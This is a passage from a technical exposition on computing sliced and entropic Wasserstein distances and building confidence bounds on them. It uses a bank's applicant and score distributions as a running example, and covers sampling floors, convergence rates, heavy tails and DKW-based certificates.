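The blurring raises the transport cost above its true minimum. Suppose half the applicants score 0 and half score 1 in both years, so W_2 is zero. With ε = 0.5, the regularised plan sends 12% of each group to the other score, giving a W_2² of 0.12 and a W_2 of 0.35. With ε = 0.1, W_2² is only 0.00005. In general, the excess cost is at most ε times the difference in entropy between the blurred plan and the best one. The entropy of any plan between two samples of n points each lies between log n and 2 log n (natural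 logarithms), so the excess is at most ε log n. To guarantee an excess below 0.01 with 1,000 applicants, the bank would need ε of about 0.0014.

With such a small ε, the iteration needs many more rounds and the entries of K become too small to represent. Two random applicants with 25 independent standardised features have an average squared distance of 50, so even with ε = 0.05 a typical entry is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. Programs avoid the rounding by working with logarithms, which is slower.

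Once the iteration has converged, the bias can only be upward, because the blurred plan is still a valid transport plan and its cost can't be below the exact one. A common correction, the Sinkhorn divergence, subtracts half the regularised cost of transporting each sample to itself. It gives zero for identical samples, but it can fall below the exact value, so it isn't an upper bound.

### Sorting, once or N times

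On a line, the bank sorts both lists and averages the gaps. *Fast Estimation of Wasserstein Distances via Regression on Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2025) puts this at order n log n in time and n in memory. SW repeats the calculation for N random directions:

```
input: samples X and Y (n rows, d columns each), order p, number N
total = 0
repeat N times:
    z = d independent standard normal numbers
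    θ = z / |z|
    a = sort(X·θ)
    b = sort(Y·θ)
    total = total + average of |a_i − b_i|^p
return (total / N)^(1/p)
```

Dividing a normal vector by its length gives a uniformly random direction, because the density of the normal vector depends only on its length. If the two samples differ in size, the merged grid of levels from the one-dimensional case replaces the plain average of gaps.

Measuring the distances between the sorted pairs in the original space gives an upper bound on the full W, as it did with the curved slices. The 2025 regression paper calls this the lifted cost. For the toy bank's eight applicants and θ = (0.6, 0.8), the lifted squared cost is 0.19, while the exact W_2² is 0.11 and the one-dimensional value is 0.053. The direction (0.8, 0.6) lowers the lifted squared cost to 0.13. The bank can try many directions and keep the lowest value.

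### The cost of one joint evaluation

Projecting one sample onto one direction takes nd multiplications, and sorting the result takes about n log n comparisons. Once the bank has sorted last year's projections, comparing a new sample with them takes N(nd + n log n) steps for the inputs. The outputs need n model calls and one more sort. With 25 features and 100 directions, the counts are:

| Step | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
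|---|---|---|
| Projecting onto one direction | 25,000 | 2.5 million |
| Sorting one projection | 10,000 | 1.7 million |
| All 100 directions | 3.5 million | 416 million |
| Model calls | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Sorting the outputs | 10,000 | 1.7 million |

With a hundred times as many applicants, the computation takes about 119 times as many steps. At a billion steps a second, processing the inputs would take 3.5 milliseconds for the smaller sample and 0.4 seconds for the larger. These figures are rough because comparisons and multiplications run at different speeds.

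The sample size n has little effect on whether the model calls dominate the computation. Computing SW on the inputs takes N(d + log n) steps per applicant, which is about 3,500 for the smaller sample and 4,200 for the larger. A logistic regression with 25 weights takes far fewer. An ensemble of 500 decision trees, each six levels deep, makes 3,000 comparisons, which is about the same amount of work. A neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units needs about 72,000 multiplications, 17 to 21 times as much work as the slicing. If the model runs on a remote service that takes 10 milliseconds per applicant, 100,000 calls made one after another take 17 minutes, and the time spent computing SW is negligible.

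A search for a counterfactual population repeats this evaluation many times. *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scores M altered samples in every round. Each differs from the current sample in at most k rows, so if the directions stay fixed, a program can project and sort only the changed rows and merge them into the existing sorted list. This takes roughly kd + k log k + n steps per direction. With n = 1,000 and k = 50, that is about 2,500 steps instead of 35,000, and the program makes 50 model calls per altered sample instead of 1,000.

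### How many directions are enough

The average one-dimensional cost over N random directions has a standard error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of that cost across directions. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many directions.

For the earlier shift of length 1 in 25 dimensions, SW_2² is 0.04, and the squared distance along a single direction has a standard deviation of 0.053. With 100 directions, the standard error is 0.0053, so a 95% interval is about 0.04 ± 0.010, or 26% either way. Reducing the standard error to 1% of the value would take about 17,800 directions.

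Sisouk, Delon and Tierny (2025), in *A User's Guide to Sampling Strategies for Sliced Optimal Transport*, suggest using the central limit theorem to choose N. The bank estimates σ from a pilot set of directions, then picks N so that 1.96·σ/√N is below the desired precision. In this example, a precision of 0.002 requires about 2,700 directions. They also note that N has to exceed d, because with fewer directions the computed distance can be zero for two different samples. A certificate also needs an explicit allowance for the error from using a finite number of directions.

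Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, found that a higher dimension can reduce the projection error. For log-concave distributions, a class that includes all Gaussians, they bound the average error in SW_p^p from finitely many directions by a constant times

$$\frac{|m_P-m_Q|^p+\|\Sigma_P\|^{p/2}+\|\Sigma_Q\|^{p/2}}{\sqrt{N d}},$$

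where m_P and m_Q are the means and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. The cost changes only gradually as the direction turns, and on a high-dimensional sphere such a function is nearly constant over most of the surface.

In simulations with 2 to 100 dimensions, the error fell as the dimension increased when the two distributions had the same mean and slightly different covariances. It rose when the means differed by 2 in every coordinate, because the distance between the means then grows with dimension.

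But a smaller error isn't necessarily a smaller share of the distance. For a shift of length 1 in one feature, with 100 directions, the figures are:

| Features | SW_2² | Standard error | Error as a share of SW_2² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.035 | 7% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.0053 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0014 | 14% |

The error shrinks only because SW_2² shrinks, and it shrinks somewhat less. A bank that multiplies SW_2 by √d to get back to standard deviations also multiplies the error, so it gains nothing from the extra dimensions. It does gain when the change is about the same in every direction. For example, if the spread of every independent feature doubled, the projected populations would be the same distance apart in every direction, and one direction would be enough.

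*APEX* (2026), a study of how to evaluate image generators, proves that when the data lie on a surface of low intrinsic dimension, that dimension determines how many directions are enough. A single set of directions then works for all comparisons between samples on the surface.

### Better directions

Independent random directions cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. One remedy is to draw them in sets of d mutually perpendicular directions. For a pure shift v, this removes the error completely, because the squared components of v along d perpendicular directions add up to |v|² by Pythagoras's theorem, so their average is exactly |v|²/d. In the 25-feature example, 25 perpendicular directions give exactly 0.04, while the estimate from 25 independent directions has a standard error of 0.011.

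The gain is still large for real changes, which are not pure shifts. *Repulsive Monte Carlo on the sphere for the sliced Wasserstein distance* (Petrovic, Bardenet and Desolneux, 2025) measured SW_1 between a reference sample of 10,000 points and the output of several sampling algorithms, using 1,000 directions each time. Perpendicular sets gave confidence intervals about two to four times narrower than independent directions did in 10 dimensions, and about two to ten times narrower in 30. Making an interval three times narrower with independent directions would take nine times as many of them. In one 30-dimensional comparison, only the perpendicular sets were precise enough to distinguish a distance of 0.0646 from one of 0.0638.

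Perpendicular directions can also make the estimate less precise. In the earlier two-applicant example, where the two features rise together in one year and one rises as the other falls in the next, the squared cost along (c, s) is the smaller of c² and s². Turning the direction by 90 degrees swaps c² and s², so the second direction always gives the same value as the first, and the bank would need twice as many directions for the same precision. Petrovic and colleagues derive the variance in general and show that perpendicular directions can raise or lower it, but that the terms that raise it get less weight as the dimension grows.

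The directions within a set also depend on one another, so the bank has to estimate the error from the differences between sets. A hundred directions in 25 dimensions make only four sets, which is too few for a reliable interval.

**Control variates** use a quantity whose average over all directions is already known. For order 2, the squared distance splits into a part due to the means and a part due to everything else:

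$$SW_2^2(P,Q)=\frac{|m_P-m_Q|^2}{d}+SW_2^2(\bar P,\bar Q),$$

where P̄ and Q̄ are the two distributions after subtracting their means. The bank can compute the first term exactly and use random directions only for the second. Petrovic and colleagues tested a version that fits the weight of the mean term to the data. On Gaussian samples in 20 dimensions, this and perpendicular directions were far ahead of every other method. It doesn't help when the means are equal.

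More elaborate control variates fit the transport cost with spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine waves. Sisouk and colleagues found that these did well up to about 10 dimensions. In higher dimensions, the number of harmonics becomes a problem. In 25 dimensions there are 324 harmonics of degree 2 and 20,150 of degree 4, so the bank couldn't fit even the degree-2 harmonics with 100 directions.

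Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces random directions with evenly spread ones. In two dimensions, the error with N equally spaced angles shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N. In a three-dimensional case where Sisouk and colleagues knew the exact answer, 10,000 evenly spread directions had about a tenth of the error of 100 million random ones. Computing the evenly spread directions took two and a half hours, although a bank could store and reuse them. The advantage disappears in high dimensions. On images with 784 pixels, distances from one quasi-random sequence recovered the true groups with a score of 0.75, compared with a perfect 1 for ordinary random directions. Sisouk and colleagues recommend quasi-Monte Carlo for up to three dimensions and sets of perpendicular directions for more than 20, so the second recommendation would apply to the bank's 25 features.

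Nguyen describes a fast approximation that uses no directions. It keeps the exact mean term and replaces the rest with the distance between two Gaussians. Under some assumptions, its error shrinks like d^(−1/8), so halving the error takes 256 times as many features. It also fails to detect the two-applicant change, because the means and the total variance are the same in both years.

### When the records can't be pooled

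Vauthier and colleagues avoid sorting. On a line, W_1 equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, so it can be estimated from random thresholds. A program projects both samples onto a random direction, draws a random threshold, compares the share of each sample below it, and multiplies the difference by the range of the data. For the toy bank's scores, which range from 0.2 to 0.9, thresholds of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.85 give estimates of 0, 0.175 and 0.35. The average over all thresholds is the correct value, 0.15, but single draws vary widely.

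For 100,000 applicants with 25 features, dropping the sort saves about 40% of the steps per direction, and the extra variance can easily cancel that saving. The method is more useful when several branches hold records that they can't share. Once the branches agree on the directions and thresholds, each one only has to report how many of its applicants fall below each threshold.

### Memory, caching and software

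SW needs little memory. The records of 100,000 applicants with 25 features take 20 MB, and a program that handles one direction at a time adds only a few lists of 100,000 numbers. If the bank compares many samples with last year's, it should fix the directions and store last year's sorted projections, which roughly halves the computation for each later comparison of the inputs. The stored projections consist of Nn numbers. They take 0.8 MB for 1,000 applicants and 100 directions, 80 MB for 100,000 applicants and 100 directions, and 8 GB for 100,000 applicants and 10,000 directions.

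Fixed directions also make comparisons between similar samples less noisy, because much of the projection error is common to both and cancels. But the error doesn't average out over repeated comparisons, and a search that keeps using the same directions can find samples that are close only along those directions.

In Python, SciPy's `wasserstein_distance` function computes W_1 on a line, and SciPy can also generate random orthogonal matrices and quasi-random sequences. The POT library (Python Optimal Transport) has exact, entropic and sliced solvers, and its sliced function accepts a stored set of directions. The default of 50 directions would give a standard error of 19% in the 25-feature shift example. Users have to check whether a function returns a distance or its p-th power. POT's sliced function returns the distance, but its exact solver returns the total cost based on the cost matrix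 it is given, which often contains squared distances. The GeomLoss library computes the Sinkhorn divergence and can do so without storing the n × n table.

In the table below, T is the number of Sinkhorn rounds, and each method's error is relative to the exact value of the distance it estimates between the two samples.

| Method | Time | Memory | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact W, linear program | up to n³ log n | n² | Rounding only |
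| Entropic W, Sinkhorn | n²d + Tn² | n², or nd if costs are recomputed | Too high by at most ε log n after convergence |
| W on a line, sorting | n log n | n | Rounding only |
| Lifted cost, N directions | N(nd + n log n) | nd | Never below W, by an unknown amount |
| SW, independent directions | N(nd + n log n) | nd, plus Nn for caching | Random, falls as 1/√N |
| SW, perpendicular sets | the same, plus about Nd² | the same | Random, usually smaller in high dimensions |
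| SW without sorting | Nnd | nd, spread over sites | Random, larger per direction |
| SW, Gaussian approximation | nd | nd | Fixed, does not fall with more computation |

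## How far a sample estimate lies from the population distance

If nothing has changed between two years, the population distance is zero, but the distance between the two samples is still positive. This is called the null case. An estimate near the average sample distance in the null case is no evidence of change.

### The distance between two samples from one population

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both years, and the bank has n applicants from each. Because scores are one-dimensional, W_1 is the area between the two samples' cumulative distribution functions. The shares of the two samples below a score x differ on average by about √(2/π)·√(2x(1 − x)/n). Integrating over x gives an average W_1 of about 0.44/√n between the samples, even though the population distance is zero.

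The German Credit example has 100 applicants a year, which gives a floor of 0.044, close to the bank's tolerance of 0.05. At that sample size, about one comparison in twenty gives an estimate above 0.08. The floor falls to 0.0044 with 10,000 applicants a year, and to 0.0014 with samples the size of the Lending Club training and test sets.

Even when the two populations differ, the plug-in estimate of W_p^p is never too low on average, though a single estimate can be. If we drew both samples many times, found the best plan each time, and averaged the plans, the averaged plan would move one population onto the other, so its cost would be at least the population W_p^p. That cost is also the average W_p^p between the samples. The same argument works for SW_p^p, one direction at a time.

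The bias shrinks as the populations move apart, so subtracting the floor doesn't correct it. Suppose last year's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 and every score rises by 0.2, so the population distance is 0.2. With 100 applicants a year, W_1 between the samples is almost always the difference between their means, which also averages 0.2. The floor for these scores is 0.035, so subtracting it would lower the average estimate to 0.165.

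With many features, the floor depends heavily on the choice of distance. The table assumes 100 applicants a year and independent, normally distributed features with standard deviation 1. The last two rows show the population distance if one feature rises by one standard deviation.

| | 1 feature | 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Average W_2² in the null case | 0.055 | between 55 and 100 |
| Average SW_2² in the null case | 0.055 | 0.055 |
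| W_2² for the shift | 1 | 1 |
| SW_2² for the shift | 1 | 0.02 |

With 50 features, the average squared distance between two unrelated applicants is 100, since each feature contributes 2. The average squared distance under the best plan is therefore at most 100. It is also at least 55, because no plan can do better than matching each applicant to the nearest of the 100 applicants in the other sample, and the squared distance to the nearest one averages at least 55. The average SW_2² is the same as for one feature, because every projection of these features is again a standard normal distribution.

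### Measuring the floor on one's own data

The bank can't calculate the floor exactly because it doesn't know the population, but it can estimate the floor by splitting last year's applicants randomly in half, as described earlier, and measuring the distance between the halves. It should use the same scaling and directions as in the real comparison. If the records are independent, the halves are two independent samples from one population. Repeating the split, say, 200 times gives a steadier average and a range.

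Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical and Topological Properties of Sliced Probability Divergences*, ran a similar experiment on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). They drew pairs of random subsets from the same collection and measured W_2 and SW_2 between them. SW_2 got close to zero with fewer images than W_2 did.

The halves are smaller than the samples in the real comparison, so the floor they give is too high. If the bank has 1,000 applicants from each year, the halves have 500 each, and the bank should divide the W_1 floor for scores by √2. Random halves also contain the same mix of months, so this floor leaves out seasonal variation. Splitting the records by date would include it.

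### Why W converges slowly in high dimensions

Suppose the applicants are spread evenly over a cube with side 1 in d dimensions. Cut the cube into cells with side 2^(−ℓ), which makes 2^(dℓ) cells. The sample's shares in these cells differ from the true shares by a total of at most about √(2^(dℓ)/n). Correcting the differences means moving that much mass over a distance of about 2^(−ℓ), so the cost at this scale is about

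$$2^{-\ell}\sqrt{\frac{2^{d\ell}}{n}}=\frac{2^{\ell(d/2-1)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

With one feature, the transport cost shrinks as the cells get finer, so the coarsest cells contribute most of the total, which is of order n^(−1/2). With two features, the transport cost is about the same at every scale, which adds a logarithmic factor. With d ≥ 3 features, the transport cost grows as the cells get finer, until there are about as many cells as applicants. These finest cells have side n^(−1/d) and contribute most of the total.

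Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, used a sum over scales like this one to prove general rates. For a bounded population P and its sample P̂ of size n, the average of W_p^p(P̂, P) is at most a constant times

- n^(−1/2) if p is greater than d/2,
- n^(−1/2) log(1 + n) if p equals d/2,
- n^(−p/d) if p is less than d/2.

They also showed that the last rate can't be improved when the population is spread evenly, because the sample leaves gaps. If n applicants fall at random into n equal cells, about 37% of the cells stay empty, and the population's mass in an empty cell has to move a distance comparable to the cell's side. With 100 applicants and 50 features, that side is 0.91, compared with 1 for the whole cube. Halving an error of order n^(−1/50) takes 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as many applicants.

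Choosing the applicants more cleverly wouldn't help, because Weed and Bach (2017) proved in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that the lower bound holds for any distribution on n points, including n hand-picked representatives. A better formula for the distance wouldn't help much either. According to Manole, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance*, earlier work had shown that estimating W between two bounded populations is as hard as estimating a population in W, apart from logarithmic factors.

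Real features are often correlated, which makes the problem easier. Weed and Bach showed that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be far below the number of columns. The rate can also change as the sample grows. If the population has diameter at most 1 and lies in m balls of radius Δ, the average W_1 between sample and population is at most 12√(m/n) for all n up to m/(2Δ)². With five tight groups of radius 0.01, the error therefore falls at the fast 1/√n rate up to 12,500 applicants. Beyond that, the error also depends on how well the sample captures the shape of each group, and the slow rate can return.

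### Why slicing removes the dimension from the rate

The error of SW_p^p is an average of one-dimensional errors. Nadjahi and colleagues used the fact that the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values:

$$\mathbb{E}\big|SW_p^p(\hat P,\hat Q)-SW_p^p(P,Q)\big|\le\mathbb{E}_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big|W_p^p(\theta\#\hat P,\theta\#\hat Q)-W_p^p(\theta\#P,\theta\#Q)\big|.$$

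Each term on the right compares samples on a line. If the expected error along each direction is at most β(n), then the expected error averaged over directions is also at most β(n), however many features there are. This doesn't require the errors along different directions to be independent, and they may be strongly related because they come from the same applicants. Using finitely many directions adds the projection error from the previous section.

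The constant in front of the rate can still depend on d. The bound that Nadjahi and colleagues derived for SW_p contains a moment of the feature vector's length. With 50 standardised features, that length is typically about 7, so the guarantee is weaker than for one feature. For log-concave populations, Nietert and colleagues replaced this factor with the largest standard deviation in any direction. For standardised features, this standard deviation is 1 if the features are independent, but about 4 if there are 50 features with pairwise correlations of 0.3.

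These are upper bounds, so the actual error can be smaller. For normal populations, the mean SW_2² in the null case is proportional to the projected variance averaged over all directions. Standardising the features makes this average variance 1 whatever their correlations, so the mean SW_2² in the null case stays at 0.055 for n = 100.

However, the SW_2² produced by a shift in one feature shrinks as d grows. In the table, a one-standard-deviation shift in one of 50 features gives an SW_2² of 0.02, well below the floor. The bank would need roughly 300 applicants a year to lower the floor to 0.02. With 100 features, the same shift gives 0.01, and the bank would need roughly 600. Nadjahi and colleagues warn that slicing makes a distance less able to tell distributions apart, which may reduce the benefit of the faster rate. W_2 does worse in this example because the shift adds 1 to a squared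 distance whose floor is at least 55.

### The distance and its p-th power

A rate for SW_p^p does not apply directly to SW_p, because taking a root magnifies small errors near zero. If an estimate of SW_2² is 0.01 too high, the error in SW_2 is 0.1 when the true SW_2² is 0, but about 0.024 when the true SW_2² is 0.04.

The sample estimate converges most slowly when the population has a gap in the middle. Suppose half the applicants score 0 and half score 1 in both years. The two samples' shares at 1 differ by order n^(−1/2), and that mass must cross the whole gap, so W_2² is of order n^(−1/2) and W_2 is of order n^(−1/4). When scores are evenly spread, mass moves only short distances, and W_2² averages exactly 1/(3(n + 1)).

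| Scores | Average W_2, n = 100 | Average W_2, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Evenly spread | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Manole and colleagues proved that n^(−1/(2p)) is the best possible worst-case rate for SW_p itself when the population distance may be arbitrarily small. They worked with a trimmed version of the distance, which leaves out a fixed share of mass at each end. The rate improves to n^(−1/2) if the projected populations have no gaps and their densities don't get too thin, or if the two populations are a fixed distance apart. The plug-in estimate achieves the faster rate in both cases, and the bank doesn't have to know which one applies.

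*Sliced Orlicz-Wasserstein* (2026) extends the distinction to a more general family of sliced distances. It gives separate rates for the distance and its p-th power, and finds that the plug-in estimate attains the best possible rate for each.

Certificates of closeness concern small distances, where the estimate of SW_2, the square root of SW_2², is least accurate. A bank that sets its tolerance on SW_2², as Cao and colleagues do, can use the faster rate for the squared distance, but changing the scale adds no information about SW_2 itself.

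### Heavy tails

The rates so far assume that extreme values are rare enough. The usual measure of this is the r-th moment, the average of |x|^r, which is finite only if large values become rare quickly. Tran derived how the error in SW_p^p depends on r, under a bound on the projected moments averaged over directions. The minimax rate is the rate of the best possible estimator in the worst population that satisfies the bound. In this section, N is the smaller of the two sample sizes, not the number of directions.

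| Bounded moment | Minimax rate for SW_p^p |
|---|---|
| r above 2p | N^(−1/2) |
| r = 2p | between (log N)^(1/4)·N^(−1/2) and (log N)^(1/2)·N^(−1/2) |
| r between p and 2p | N^(−(r−p)/r) |
| r = p | the error need not shrink |

The slow rates come from rare, distant groups that a sample may miss. Suppose one population sits entirely at 0. In the other, a share 1/(2n) of applicants lies at distance a from 0, and everyone else is at 0. A sample of n applicants misses the distant group with probability (1 − 1/(2n))^n, which is about 61%, and then shows no difference at all. The true W_p^p is a^p/(2n). If the r-th moment may be at most 1, the group can lie as far out as a = (2n)^(1/r), which gives W_p^p = (2n)^(−(r−p)/r). For p = 2, the sample can miss the following amounts of W_2²:

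| Bounded moment | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| r = 3 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| r = 4 | 0.022 | 0.0022 |
| r = 5 | 0.010 | 0.0007 |

With r = 2, a larger sample doesn't reduce the worst-case error, because a smaller group can lie proportionally further out. So no estimator is uniformly consistent, meaning that no sample size guarantees a small error for every population that satisfies the bound. For a particular population, the error may still shrink as the sample grows.

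With r = 3, the missed amount shrinks as n^(−1/3), so 100 times as many applicants reduce it by only a factor of 4.6. With r = 5, it is smaller than the ordinary error of order n^(−1/2), which no method can avoid. For example, 10,000 applicants can't reliably distinguish a population with 50% of its mass at some point from one with 50.25% there.

The case r = 4 lies on the boundary r = 2p. A population can then have groups at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each rarer than the last, with each contributing about equally to the error. The number of groups that matter grows like log N, which produces the logarithmic factor. Tran proved that the worst-case error of the plug-in estimate is of order √(log N/N). Whether another estimator could do better is an open question, but any improvement would be by a factor of at most about (log N)^(1/4).

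A bank's scores between 0 and 1 and its capped ratios have finite moments of every order, so the fast rate applies to them. It may not apply to uncapped income. If the share of applicants who earn more than x falls as x^(−3), only moments below the third are finite. The guaranteed rate for SW_2² is then slightly slower than N^(−1/3), while SW_1, which needs only a little more than two moments, keeps N^(−1/2). Capping income or taking its logarithm would help, but the bank would then be comparing a different quantity. The bank can't tell from its sample which moments of income are finite, because every moment of a finite sample is finite.

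### Why a rate is not a certificate

A rate of N^(−1/2) means the average error is at most C/√N for some constant C. With 10,000 applicants, the error bound is 0.001 if C is 0.1 and 0.1 if C is 10, so a bank with a tolerance of 0.05 needs to know C. In Tran's results, C depends on p, r and the bound on the moments, which the bank doesn't know. Fournier and Guillin also don't specify their constant.

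Fournier (2022) shows in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* that, for scores between 0 and 1, the average W_1 between a sample and its population is at most 2.42/√n. By this bound, guaranteeing an average of at most 0.05 takes about 2,340 applicants. A direct argument gives a tighter bound for one-dimensional scores. The average gap between the sample and population cumulative distribution functions is at most 1/(2√n) at every score, so W_1 averages at most 0.5/√n and 100 applicants are enough.

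With 25 features and a population inside a ball of diameter 1, Fournier's bound for a sample of n applicants is 5.60/n^(1/25). For 100,000 applicants that is 3.5, which is uninformative because no two points in the ball are more than 1 apart. The bound doesn't fall below 1 until n exceeds about 5 × 10¹⁸. Fournier estimates that the constants for eight or more features are at worst about 15 times too large. Even the best possible constant would leave the bank with a bound of at least 0.28 for 100,000 applicants, because the true distance between sample and population is at least that large when applicants are spread evenly over the ball.

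These bounds also concern the average error over many possible samples, while the bank has only one sample. An average error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 0.2 in one sample out of twenty. An upper confidence limit has to control how often such errors occur, using only constants that the bank knows or can compute from its data.

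## Turning an estimate into an upper bound that holds with a stated probability

For distributions on a line, an old inequality bounds the sampling error using only the number of observations. Manole and colleagues used it to build confidence intervals for W and SW that are valid at any sample size. From each sample, they compute limits on every quantile of the population it came from, then find the largest distance that these limits allow.

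### A band around each quantile function

Let F(x) be the share of the population that scores x or less, and F̂(x) the same share among the bank's n applicants. In 1956, Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz bounded the largest difference between the two curves, and Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990. For independent applicants from any population whatsoever,

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sup_x|\hat F(x)-F(x)|>\beta\Big)\le 2e^{-2n\beta^2}.$$

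The bank has two samples. If it accepts a total error probability of α, it can let the bound fail with probability α/2 for each sample. Solving 2e^(−2nβ²) = α/2 gives the half-width

$$\beta_n=\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

With α = 0.1, the half-width is 0.19 for 50 applicants, 0.136 for 100 and 0.043 for 1,000.

A limit on shares is also a limit on quantiles. If the two curves are never more than β apart, then for every level u

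$$\hat F^{-1}(u-\beta)\ \le\ F^{-1}(u)\ \le\ \hat F^{-1}(u+\beta).$$

With 1,000 applicants, the population's median score therefore lies between the sample's 45.7% and 54.3% quantiles. With 50 applicants, it lies between the 31% and 69% quantiles. Limits of this kind hold for all quantile levels at once with probability 1 − α/2.

Near either end of the distribution, the band has a limit on only one side. With 1,000 applicants and u = 0.98, the upper limit would be the sample's 102.3% point, which doesn't exist, so the population's 98% point could be anywhere above the sample's 93.7% point.

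### The largest gap the bands allow

Write G for the other population's distribution function and m for the size of its sample. When both bands hold, the gap between the two population quantiles at level u is at most

$$D(u)=\max\big\{\hat F^{-1}(u+\beta_n)-\hat G^{-1}(u-\beta_m),\ \ \hat G^{-1}(u+\beta_m)-\hat F^{-1}(u-\beta_n)\big\}.$$

Similarly, the gap is at least A(u), the largest of F̂⁻¹(u − β_n) − Ĝ⁻¹(u + β_m), Ĝ⁻¹(u − β_m) − F̂⁻¹(u + β_n) and zero.

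Because the limits run out near the ends, Manole and colleagues work with a trimmed distance, which leaves a share δ of the mass at each end out of the comparison:

$$W_{p,\delta}(P,Q)=\Big(\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\int_\delta^{1-\delta}\big|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\big|^p\,du\Big)^{1/p}.$$

They proved that for every p ≥ 1, every δ from 0 up to but not including 1/2, and every pair of populations on the line, the following holds with probability at least 1 − α:

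$$\Big(\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\int_\delta^{1-\delta}A(u)^p\,du\Big)^{1/p}\le\ W_{p,\delta}(P,Q)\ \le\Big(\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\int_\delta^{1-\delta}D(u)^p\,du\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The right-hand side is the upper confidence limit. The two samples may depend on each other, because the proof only adds the two failure probabilities, but the applicants within each sample must be independent.

Take the earlier example of scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 that all rise by 0.2. The gap is 0.2 at every level, so the trimmed and untrimmed distances are both 0.2 for any p. If the samples are spread as evenly as their populations, D(u) is 0.2 + 1.6β and A(u) is 0.2 − 1.6β, or zero if that is negative. With α = 0.1:

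| Applicants each year | Half-width β | Mass to trim, both ends together | 90% interval for the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.192 | over 38% | 0 to 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.136 | over 27% | 0 to 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | over 8.6% | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | over 2.7% | 0.18 to 0.22 |

With 100 applicants a year, the bank can't rule out either no change in the scores or a change twice as large as the true one.

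### What trimming leaves out

If the values have no known bounds, the upper limit is infinite unless δ exceeds β. No method can avoid this without further assumptions, because a sample can miss a rare, distant group that accounts for most of W. Manole and colleagues note that a known bound on the moments would be enough to make the ends of the band finite, but they don't pursue this because they want intervals that need no such assumption.

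The trimmed distance can be zero even when the populations differ. Suppose everyone scored 0.2 last year, and this year 10% of applicants score 1 while the rest still score 0.2. With δ = 0.1, trimming removes all the levels where the scores changed, so the trimmed distance is 0, although W_1 is 0.08 and W_2² is 0.064. The applicants who now score 1 may be the ones who matter most to a lender.

Trimming can also raise the distance, because the factor 1/(1 − 2δ) makes it an average over only the remaining levels. If the middle half of the levels each move by 0.1 and the rest don't move, W_1 is 0.05, but trimming a quarter of the levels at each end gives 0.1. So an upper or lower bound on the trimmed distance doesn't necessarily hold for W, and the bank has to state δ in its certificate.

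### Outputs between 0 and 1 need no trimming

For risk scores, the bank knows that no value lies below 0 or above 1. This gives a simple limit on the untrimmed W_1. By the triangle inequality,

$$W_1(P,Q)\le W_1(\hat P,\hat Q)+W_1(\hat P,P)+W_1(\hat Q,Q).$$

Each sample's cumulative distribution function stays within β of its population's over an interval of length 1, and W_1 is the area between them, so each of the last two terms is at most β. With n applicants in both years, the limit is

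$$W_1(P,Q)\le W_1(\hat P,\hat Q)+2\beta_n.$$

The margin 2β is 0.38 for 50 applicants, 0.27 for 100 and 0.086 for 1,000. A bank with a tolerance of 0.05 needs at least 2,952 applicants a year for the margin alone to be within that tolerance. Even if nothing has changed, the estimate averages 0.44/√n for evenly spread scores, so the upper bound falls below 0.05 on average only with about 4,000 applicants a year.

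The comparison with a target needs a smaller margin if the bank knows the target distribution exactly, for example because it chose a Beta distribution. Only the outputs then have sampling error, so their band can use all of α. The margin is √(log(2/α)/2n), which is 0.12 for 100 applicants instead of 0.27.

For W_2², the bank can start from the trimmed integral and add an allowance for the tails. The levels outside δ and 1 − δ have total length 2δ, and no squared gap between scores exceeds 1, so

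$$W_2^2(P,Q)\le\int_\delta^{1-\delta}D(u)^2\,du+2\delta.$$

The factor 1/(1 − 2δ) disappears because the integral is now part of an untrimmed distance. But the allowance raises the limit substantially. With 1,000 applicants, δ must be at least 0.043 for the bands to stay inside the sample, so the limit can't fall below 0.086.

A better method is to keep every level and cut the bands off at 0 and 1. The bank uses 0 wherever the band requires a quantile below the sample's lowest level, and 1 wherever it requires one above the highest. D(u) is then at most 1 everywhere, so the integral of D(u)² over the tails never exceeds 2δ and is usually far smaller. For two identical, evenly spread samples of 1,000 scores, this method gives an upper limit of 0.007 on W_2², compared with 0.093 using the flat allowance.

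The benefit depends on where the scores lie. If half the applicants score 0 and half score 1, D(u) is 1 for all levels within β of the median. The limit on W_2² is then 2β, or 0.086 for 1,000 applicants, even when the two samples are identical. The limit on W_p is (2β)^(1/p), which rises with the order p. With 10,000 applicants, it is 0.16 for p = 2 and 0.64 for p = 8. Manole and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with up to 50,000 observations. For populations with a gap in the middle, the intervals shrank more slowly as the sample grew when the order was higher, across orders from 1 to 16, but for evenly spread populations the order made almost no difference.

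### Sharper bands near the ends

The half-width β is the same at every level, although a sample estimates small shares much more precisely than shares near one half. If none of 100 applicants scores above 0.5, a binomial calculation for that one threshold gives 95% confidence that at most 3% of the population does, while the band above allows up to 13.6%.

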